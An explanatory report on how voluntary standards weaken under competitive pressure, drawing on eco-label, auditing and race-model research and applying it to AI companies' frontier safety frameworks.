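# How voluntary standards weaken under competitive pressure, and what this means for AI safety commitments

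## What voluntary standards are and how they weaken

A voluntary standard is a set of criteria that no law obliges a firm to adopt. A single firm, an industry body, an alliance or a community of volunteers may run one. The criteria can cover matters as different as how a timber company fells trees, how a bank counts the emissions it finances, and how software encodes video. World trade law also distinguishes standards, which producers can choose whether to follow, from technical regulations, which are mandatory, according to course materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025).

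Firms join voluntary standards by choice, so they can also leave. A legislature that tightens a limit on river pollution has little reason to worry that polluters will opt out of the law, but a voluntary body has to consider whether its members will stay. An exit threat is the prospect that members will leave, or join a laxer rival, if the criteria stay as they are. Much of the debate about voluntary standards concerns how often exit threats weaken the criteria and what prevents this.

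### Who writes the criteria, who checks and who pays

The standard-setter is the body that writes and amends the criteria, and its make-up varies a good deal. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese compares several well-studied examples in *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, and in all of them the firms that will have to meet the criteria help to write them. Technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization write ISO 14001, a standard for how organisations manage their environmental impacts. These committees work largely by consensus, and their experts come from companies, trade associations, government agencies, universities and consumer groups. In forestry, the World Wildlife Fund and other organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 out of concern about deforestation. Two years later the American timber and paper industry's trade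 association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a code of conduct for its members, and an independent non-profit has since taken it over.

The voting rules determine how much influence those firms have. The FSC sorts its members into economic, social and environmental chambers and gives each chamber the same voting weight, so that timber companies cannot outvote everyone else by joining in large numbers. Chamber voting, in the strict sense, divides voters into interest groups like these and requires approval from each group.

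A certifier is an organisation that checks whether a firm meets the criteria, and the firm often chooses and pays it. Forest owners who want SFI certification find and pay their own auditor. The FSC accredits its certifiers and reviews them every year, but the forest business still chooses and pays one. An ISO 14001 audit reportedly costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. A certifier that fails a client may lose that client. ISO's system has some protections against this. An accreditation authority watches new auditors at work, and auditors may not sell consulting services to a firm they are certifying. Even so, Coglianese sees little realistic chance of a firm losing its ISO 14001 certificate, since it can keep the certificate by correcting the faults an auditor finds, and the public never sees the audit results.

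Some firms adopt voluntary standards because they hope to charge more for a labelled product. Others want a better reputation, less government interference, or access to certain buyers. Coglianese traces the appeal of ISO 14001 to the early 1990s, when companies noticed that environmental concerns were affecting customers and investors, and many hoped that visibly managing their own affairs would ease the pressure for new regulation. Access to buyers mattered for LEED, a voluntary rating for green buildings. In 2003 the US General Services Administration, which manages federal property, began to require that new federal buildings meet LEED, and it later raised the required grade to Gold. Builders who want federal contracts have had little choice but to comply since. The agency is acting as a gatekeeper, which is a party outside the regulated firms that can shut a non-compliant firm out of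 the market.

These motives determine what a firm would lose by leaving. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, trace the power of private standard-setters to buyers who demand products that meet particular requirements. If a firm's largest customer insists on one label, the firm's threat to leave is not very credible. A firm that joined to look responsible can switch to any label that outsiders find good enough.

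### The ways a standard can weaken

Stringency is how demanding a standard is. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether competition between labels lowers or raises stringency, and Judge-Lord and colleagues found that the disagreement often came from measuring different things. They distinguish scope, prescriptiveness and performance level. Scope is the range of issues a standard addresses. Prescriptiveness is how many of those issues carry mandatory requirements. Performance level is how much a requirement demands, such as the limit it sets on the area a forester may clear at once. A single revision can raise one of these and lower another, so two careful scholars can report opposite results for the same revision.

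Even these three do not cover everything, since Judge-Lord and colleagues deliberately left auditing and enforcement out. A fuller list is easier to follow with one invented case. Suppose a label for textile dye works limits the dye residue in waste water to 5 milligrams per litre. It could weaken in any of these ways:

- A lower threshold: the standard-setter raises the permitted residue to 20 milligrams, so that dirtier water now passes.
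- A narrower scope: the limit stays at 5 milligrams but no longer applies to subcontractors, who do half the dyeing.
- "Must" turned into "may": the sentence "mills must test their water weekly" becomes "mills may test their water weekly".
- A changed default rule: an exemption for small mills used to lapse unless two thirds of members voted to renew it, and now it continues unless two thirds vote to end it.
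- Lax auditing of unchanged criteria: inspectors start to announce their visits a month ahead and accept water samples that the mill has collected.
- Displacement by a laxer rival label: a trade association launches its own river-friendly mark with a limit of 50 milligrams, and most of the mills move to it.

The default rule determines what happens to a requirement or an exemption when no decision reaches the needed majority. This is common in a divided organisation, and whoever benefits from the default gets their way each time. In the dye works example, a bloc with just over a third of the votes can now keep the exemption forever, whereas previously a bloc of the same size could have ended it.

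Comparing the old and new texts of a standard can show a raised limit, a narrower scope or a "must" that has become a "may". Such changes are fairly common. Jaffee (2012) argues that corporate co-optation of the fair trade coffee movement happened mainly through the weakening of its standards. A changed default rule is harder to spot because it may be in the voting procedures rather than the criteria. Lax auditing and displacement leave the text unchanged. A standard-setter can therefore truthfully say that it has never lowered its criteria even when the outcomes are getting worse, such as when rivers become more polluted.

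### Erosion and adaptation

Loosening a standard is sometimes justified, because standards contain mistakes and people learn. This report uses "erosion" to mean a change that requires less protection against the same risk, without new evidence that the protection was unnecessary. Adaptation is a change justified by new evidence about the risk or about what works, and it can tighten or loosen the criteria.

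A change to a standard is erosion if it reduces protection against a risk that still exists and the standard-setter has no new evidence that the lost protection was unnecessary. With such evidence, the change is adaptation. The dye limit's increase from 5 milligrams to 20 could be either, and the amended text would be the same. If toxicologists had meanwhile found that fish live normally at 20, the change would be adaptation. If the three largest mills had threatened to leave and nobody had learned anything new about the effect on fish, it would be erosion.

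Erosion in this sense can still be a defensible decision. A strict label that covers four mills may protect a river less than a mediocre one that covers forty, so a standard-setter who relaxes a standard because members threaten to leave may be right to do so. The change still counts as erosion because it responds to what competitors are doing, not to new information about the risk. Whether the standard-setter had a better option is a separate question.

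Outsiders often cannot carry out the second step, because it depends on what the standard-setter knew and why it acted. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem while scoring the safety policies of twelve AI companies, two of which changed their texts during the work. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, concludes that without a change log and a stated rationale, observers cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. A company might soften a commitment because it found the original badly calibrated. The change might also mean very little, since a company can simplify its public document while making its internal process stricter.

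A published reason for loosening a standard may be a pretext, but it lets outsiders check which study the standard-setter relied on and whether that study existed before the pressure to loosen did. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in its 2026 revision, it explained why at length, so critics could dispute its reasoning. Outsiders can also judge a change more easily if the standard-setter has said in advance how much risk it accepts. If the dye label had promised "no measurable harm to fish", outsiders could test whether the new limit kept that promise.

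### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Most are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for specified safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast these with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk would be too much, for instance as a maximum increase in the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. Capability thresholds lead to "if-then" commitments, under which a company must have certain protections in place if a model has a given capability. The second version of OpenAI's framework, for example, has a threshold for a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI says it will not deploy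 a model that has reached this level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. UK government guidance on emerging safety practices describes the same pattern and adds a readiness to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are missing. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. The main structural difference from an eco-label is that the company sets its own standard and, for the most part, certifies itself, so it has no organisation to leave and can rewrite the criteria if they become inconvenient.

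METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the signatories agree to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish a framework, and not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agree to explain publicly any change in their approach and the reasons for it, which is the information needed for the test for erosion. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,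 Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each company still writes its own criteria. Companies revise their frameworks often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described the newest frameworks of five leading developers as fuller than before, but sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority.

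### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Research on how standards weaken takes several forms, each suited to different questions. Economic models work out what follows from assumptions about costs, buyers and rivals. They can show which conditions determine an outcome, such as whether buyers can tell a strict label from a lax one, but not how often those conditions hold in real markets.

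Experiments provide the best evidence about causes. If researchers randomly assign some auditors to a new payment system and those auditors then report more pollution, the payment system is very likely the reason. But the result comes from one industry in one place, usually over a few years. Statistical studies of existing programmes can cover many more industries, places and years, but firms choose whether to join a voluntary standard, and those that join may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. Coglianese credits the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski with perhaps the best attempt to correct for this for ISO 14001. After the correction, certified facilities spent on average one week less out of compliance with government regulation than other facilities, a real but small difference.

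Case histories can trace a decision from the first complaint to the final text, including who threatened to leave and what the standard-setter said at the time. They are a poor guide to how often standards weaken, because few historians study labels that kept their criteria for twenty years. Recorded votes show more exactly who supported a change and which rule blocked it, but not why members voted as they did. They also omit proposals that members never put forward because they expected to lose.

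Comparing successive versions of a text shows precisely what changed and when, so it is the natural method for studying AI safety frameworks. However, it does not reveal what happens outside the text, such as lax auditing. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's documented commitments may not match what the company does.

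## Theories of why competition weakens or strengthens a standard

In the simplest model of a race to the bottom, two firms each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard or drop it, and each firm's payoff depends on both decisions. The numbers in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B keeps the safeguard | Firm B drops it |
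| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A keeps the safeguard | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Firm A drops it | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both firms do best if both keep the safeguard. But a firm that keeps it alone gets nothing, because the other firm takes its customers. A firm that expects its rival to drop the safeguard should therefore drop it too, for a payoff of 2. Both keeping it and both dropping it can last, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

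If Firm B keeps the safeguard with probability p, keeping it is worth 4p to Firm A and dropping it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so Firm A should keep it only if p is above two thirds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the general version of this condition and uses it to identify five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, gain more from joint restraint, lose little by being restrained alone, gain little by exploiting a restrained rival, and do badly when everyone cuts corners. A gatekeeper, such as a large customer, can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion of the rival. If it lowers the payoff from dropping the safeguard by one unit, the confidence Firm A needs falls from two thirds to one third.

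If the payoff for dropping the safeguard alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm then gets a higher payoff by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does, so trust is not enough to sustain cooperation in a single round. Askell and colleagues point out that any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. Firms in a stag hunt may need only good information about each other, while firms in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties or repeated dealings in which they can retaliate.

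It is unclear which game AI companies are in. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These statements and Anthropic's collective-action argument for its 2026 revision are what one would expect from firms that prefer joint restraint, but such statements are easy to make. Other researchers assume much worse incentives. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play such games, uses a two-company race in which a company with a safe rival earns 2.4 per round by developing unsafely and 1.0 by developing safely. With an unsafe rival, it earns 2.0 by developing unsafely and 0.6 by developing safely. Two unsafe companies therefore earn more per round than two safe ones,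 and the only drawback of unsafe development is a growing risk of a setback later.

The race to the bottom also needs a reward for speed. Askell and colleagues assume that whoever is first gains at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that this may not be true in AI. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive for the company responsible.

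### How many rivals there are, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e, enmity, is how much a team minds losing.

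Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win without cutting safety and so expects to lose less by cutting it.

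Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is safest at any level of enmity when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because knowledge gives them reasons to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak may do so to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind may do so to stay ahead. When enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Extra teams usually raise the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and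 capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The percentages are not forecasts. In the model behind them, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to its rivals. The conclusion about information changes in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to each other. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while a safety threshold (the state of alignment research, for example) advances at a fixed slower speed, g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

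The result depends on how risky racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, joint restraint is stable and permanent racing is not. In between, either outcome is possible. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they paced themselves together. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing immediately, so it races. This middle range is again a stag hunt. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both favour restraint.

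Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they deploy a model. In the middle range, provided the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, joint restraint now survives only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator.

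The two papers reach seemingly contradictory conclusions about information because they describe different uses of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' single race, a team uses what it knows about a rival's capability to decide whether to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's continuing race, a firm can also use that knowledge to catch a rival that has stopped cooperating and respond in time. Both effects probably exist in practice. Firms that follow a voluntary standard deal with each other for years, so the continuing race seems to be the better model for most of them.

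### Choosing a certifier

Many voluntary standards also have an audience, such as buyers or investors who rely on a label because they cannot inspect the product themselves. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study what happens when those seeking approval can choose who gives it. Their usual case is a technology's owner, whom they call the sponsor, seeking an endorsement from a standard-setter. The same reasoning applies to a firm choosing among certifiers or labels.

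*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) restates the model in three steps. First, the sponsor picks a certifier and decides what concessions to offer users, such as a free patent licence. The certifier then learns the technology's quality, which is hidden from users, and decides whether to endorse it. Finally, users decide whether to adopt the technology, knowing how sympathetic the certifier is to sponsors. They adopt if the technology's known appeal, the concessions and the hidden quality they now expect add up to at least zero.

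A stricter certifier rejects more technologies, but users have more confidence in its endorsement. A technology's sponsor therefore wants the most lenient certifier that users still believe. Suppose that a technology's hidden quality is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10, and that its known appeal is −1. Users will adopt it if they expect its hidden quality to be at least +1. A certifier that rejects everything below −8 is just strict enough, because the technologies it endorses have an average hidden quality of +1, and the sponsor has a 90% chance of approval. A certifier with a cut-off of −9 would approve more often, but users would ignore its endorsements because the average would be only +0.5.

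A less attractive technology, with a known appeal of −4, needs a certifier that rejects everything below −2, which gives it only a 60% chance of approval. If the sponsor offers users a concession worth 1, a cut-off of −4 is enough and the chance rises to 70%. So the less attractive a proposal is, the stricter its certifier and the larger its concessions. People commonly fear the opposite, that the worst products end up with the laxest label.

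Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on the rules of nearly 60 standard-setting bodies, mostly their requirements for patent owners. Bodies that were friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and this link was stronger in fields where sponsors had many bodies to choose from. The friendlier bodies also tended to handle more mature technologies, which presumably needed less help to convince users. These results fit the theory, but a comparison of rules at one point in time cannot show that sponsors' shopping among bodies produced them.

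In the model, certifiers can be only so lenient, because a certifier that nobody believes is useless even to its own clients. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) likewise finds that a standard-setter can certify effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. But this limit on leniency depends on users knowing how lenient each certifier is. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) mentions a website that was tracking 410 eco-labels at the time, and few shoppers could have known the differences among them. A shopper who gives every green label the same credit rewards the laxest one as much as the strictest. Large professional buyers are more likely to know the differences.

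### Strict criteria or more members

A standard-setter that relaxes its criteria to gain members may still do more good overall. Suppose a label requires each member to make 4 units of environmental improvement, and 30 of an industry's 100 firms join. Total improvement is 30 × 4 = 120 units. If the standard-setter then halves the requirement to 2 units and membership rises to 70, the total is 70 × 2 = 140. This is erosion if the standard-setter has learned nothing new about the risk, but the environment is still 20 units better off. This is the strongest case for relaxing criteria, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

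However, the net gain is only 20 units. The 40 new members add 80, but the 30 original members halve their effort, which loses 60. If the original members had stayed at 4 units each, the total would have been 200. They may also cut back further, for instance because the relaxed label comes with weaker audits. If they drop to 1 unit each, the total falls to 110, below the 120 achieved under the strict label.

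The relaxed label can also attract too few members. It needs 60 to match the old total of 120. If buyers notice the change, trust the label less and pay less for labelled products, membership becomes unprofitable for the firms with the highest costs. If that leaves 55 members, the total is again 110. If buyers stop paying anything extra for the label, firms that joined for the premium have no reason to stay, and the improvement is lost when they leave.

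Fischer and Lyon model this trade-off with two labels. Firms differ in how much a unit of improvement costs them. Buyers pay more for a stricter label, but each extra unit of strictness adds less to the price than the last. A firm joins if the higher price covers its costs, so tightening a label drives out the members with the highest costs. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) sets its label to maximise total improvement, which is strictness multiplied by the share of firms that join, while an industry association sets its label to maximise profit. If only one of them has a label, the NGO's is stricter under most common assumptions about how costs vary.

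When both labels exist, the firms with the lowest costs of improving choose the NGO's. The association is left with higher-cost firms, so it sets a laxer standard than it would if its label were the only one. Fischer and Lyon solve one case fully, with firms' unit costs spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. The last column shows strictness multiplied by the share of firms, summed across the two labels where both exist.

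| | Strictness | Share of firms | Total improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NGO label only | 9.00 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry label only | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both: NGO label, industry label | 9.00, 1.53 | 8.4%, 42.3% | 1.40 |

The industry label has exactly zero net effect on the environment here. It brings in many firms that had no label, but nearly half of the NGO's members switch to it and do much less than before.

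Fischer and Lyon used simulations to explore other patterns of cost, and found that a rival label could either help or do harm. It tended to help when a few firms could improve cheaply and most could not. Few firms in such an industry would join a strict label on its own, so a laxer one mostly recruits firms that would otherwise have done nothing. Rival labels tended to do harm when firms had similar costs, because both labels then competed for the same members. They also did harm when most firms could improve cheaply and only a few could not. Fischer and Lyon suggest that rival labels may therefore be useful in a young industry and harmful later, once cheap methods have spread.

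Buyers' behaviour also mattered. In one simulation, where buyers paid most of the extra price for fairly modest standards, the NGO loosened its label in response to the rival, but its share of firms still fell from 80% to 20%. Total improvement fell in every simulation in which the NGO loosened its label, and sometimes rose and sometimes fell when the NGO tightened it. Industry profits rose in every case, so an association has a reason to launch a label whether or not it helps the environment.

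These results assume that buyers understand both labels perfectly, which favours the labels. Fischer and Lyon describe an earlier model by Ben Youssef and Abderrazak (2009) in which a second label always improves environmental protection if buyers know which label is stricter, and reduces it if they do not. A single label with silver and gold levels might avoid some of this confusion. Fischer and Lyon (2019) analyse such labels in *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* and find that extra levels are not always worthwhile, partly because their value depends on how many producers can improve cheaply.

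### Who can block a change

In the models so far, a single decision-maker sets the standard, but many standard-setters have members who vote. The political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players offers a way to think about these. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The theory's main prediction, which the textbook chapter *Veto Players* (2013) covers, is that policy is more stable when there are many veto players and they want different things.

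The label for dye works described earlier limits dye residue to 5 milligrams per litre. Suppose the mills want a limit of 20, the towns downstream want 4 and an environmental group wants 2. If a simple majority is enough and the mills have most of the votes, the limit rises to 20. If all three groups have to agree, as they would if each had its own voting chamber in a system like the Forest Stewardship Council's, the towns and the environmental group block 20, the mills block 4 and 2, and the limit stays at 5. Requiring every group's approval therefore makes the standard as hard to strengthen as it is to weaken.

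This protection covers the standard's wording but not necessarily the river. If the mills switch to a more toxic dye that the label does not mention, they can veto adding it. The environmental group could likewise veto a looser limit, even if new research showed that 20 milligrams was harmless. Both problems are worse where the risk or the technology changes quickly.

When all three groups have to agree, any one of them can keep the default in place, so the default decides whom a deadlock favours, as it did with the exemption for small mills. A default can also change over time. If the limit falls by half a milligram each year unless all three groups agree to stop, the mills' veto no longer helps them, because the limit keeps falling while the groups disagree.

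The outcome also depends on who writes the proposals. Sometimes every group would accept any of several versions of a change, and whoever drafts the text can pick the one it likes best. *Veto Players* describes this as a limit on the basic theory. The number of veto players helps predict whether policy will change, but predicting the new policy requires knowing who proposes and who responds.

A veto binds only the members who stay. If a veto blocks the 20-milligram limit that some mills want, those mills can leave and start a laxer label, which brings back the problem of competing labels. A standard-setter may therefore lose members by adopting a rule that prevents erosion. A company that writes its own AI safety framework has the opposite problem, because no outsider can veto changes unless the company or a law grants that power.

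### Predictions to test

These theories have consequences that experiments, case histories and voting records can check:

- If firms are in a stag hunt, they should keep their safeguards while they can see rivals doing the same, and cuts should follow a visible cut by someone else. In a prisoner's dilemma, firms should cut even when their rivals hold firm.
- Close competition should make cuts more likely. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about information, outside monitoring should reduce them. If Armstrong and colleagues' model is the better guide, learning that a rival is close should lead to more cuts.
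- Certifiers should be more lenient when the firms they inspect choose and pay them, particularly if buyers cannot judge the certifier. Changing who chooses and pays should change what the auditors report.
- An industry label that competes with a strict NGO label should be the laxer of the two. It should draw mostly new firms where costs differ widely, and mostly the strict label's existing members where costs are similar.
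- Relaxing criteria should increase total benefit only if enough new firms join to make up for what the old members stop doing. Growth in membership alone would not show this.
- Bodies that require more approvals should change their criteria less in both directions, and members who lose votes should be more likely to leave. When a vote falls short, the default rule should predict who gets their way.

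## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors and self-regulating industries

Firms often choose and pay the certifiers who inspect them, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. The same conflict of interest would arise if AI companies chose and paid the outside reviewers of their risk reports.

Most studies of this problem hold the criteria fixed and measure how honestly auditors apply them, so they provide evidence about lax auditing but little about whether standard-setters raise thresholds or narrow the scope. Several examine legally required tests, because governments keep good records of those. A factory owner or driver who must pass such a test can look for a lenient inspector but cannot leave the scheme, so an exit threat in these studies means a threat to switch inspectors.

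### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where the High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which takes pollution readings in three seasons and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Anticipating a conflict of interest, the court limited a firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and an auditor who files a false report can lose its licence. Yet the regulators, auditors and plants interviewed for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably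 not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random half of them under a new system. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

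Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old system. This table's first two rows show how many readings for particulates, an air pollutant, were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The last row covers all pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the particulate limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Just below the particulate limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
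| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but 59% of the re-checks found levels above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system, where it had no client to please, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

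Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. For a common measure of organic pollution in waste water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. The improvement came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings account for part of it, and the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

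The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded ten times the limit. A voluntary labeling program can withdraw a certificate but cannot close a plant or cut off its electricity, and losing a certificate matters only to firms that need one.

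Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay and keep misreporting if nobody re-checked their work, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, by an estimate that the researchers call far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

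Strobl and Xia (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, found similar evidence in finance. They compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### What happens when a rival arrives

If auditors are lenient to keep clients, they should be more lenient where clients can switch to another auditor. Vehicle inspections are a good test because there are millions of them and each result is a simple pass or fail. New York State licenses private garages to test emissions and fixes the price, so a garage can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A loyal customer may also bring years of repair work.

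In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. For each additional rival within 0.2 miles, a station's pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher. About 7% of cars failed on average, so this difference amounts to roughly one fewer failure in every hundred.

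Busy areas might have higher pass rates for reasons other than cheating, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should not matter. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also had no effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. The effect was strongest, at about 0.25 points per rival, for cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose looser test rules make it easier for a mechanic to hide a fault, and close to zero for newer cars. New stations responded to rivals more strongly than established ones did. Nobody observed cheating directly, but it is hard to explain all of these patterns without it.

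*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, a 2026 study by Barahona, Montero and Skorin, found that competition between vehicle inspection firms in Chile had a much larger effect than one failing car in a hundred. The Chilean government uses public tenders to decide how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market. About half of the markets had only one firm, and the government held tenders to bring more firms into 13 markets. The researchers used over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare results for the same cars and the same firms before and after a rival arrived.

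A rival's entry raised the overall pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions tests alone, the pass rate rose about 5 points from 90%, so inspectors rejected half as many polluting cars. The effect was largest where one firm had held a monopoly, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, and found almost no effect. Most of the damage seems to happen when the first rival arrives, so it doesn't show up in studies of crowded markets.

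Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened, when the existing firms already knew it was coming. The prospect of losing customers was enough to make inspectors more lenient.

Measured air pollution rose by about 20% in the markets that a new rival entered. Barahona and colleagues found no effect on traffic accidents, perhaps because drivers notice bad brakes and repair them anyway. The effect on air quality may vary by place, since Sanders and Sandler (2020) found that repairs after failed tests in California made no measurable difference to air pollution.

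The Chilean result also bears on the stag hunt described earlier. In Barahona and colleagues' model, two inspection firms share the same pool of customers whether both are honest or both are lenient, but leniency puts their licences at risk, so both do better if both are honest. Yet inspectors became lenient as soon as they had a rival, even though the government already enforced the rules intensively. A shared interest in keeping a safeguard may not be enough to preserve it, even with only two firms. Barahona and colleagues propose giving each market to a single firm chosen by public tender, or assigning drivers to stations. Like random assignment in Gujarat, either would stop customers from shopping for a lenient inspector.

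Competition might do less harm where outsiders can eventually find out whether the inspector was right. Credit ratings are an example, because outsiders can see whether a borrower rated safe repays its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others.

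As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became a poorer guide to bond yields and defaults. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds rated "investment grade". In one version of the analysis, companies rated below that grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

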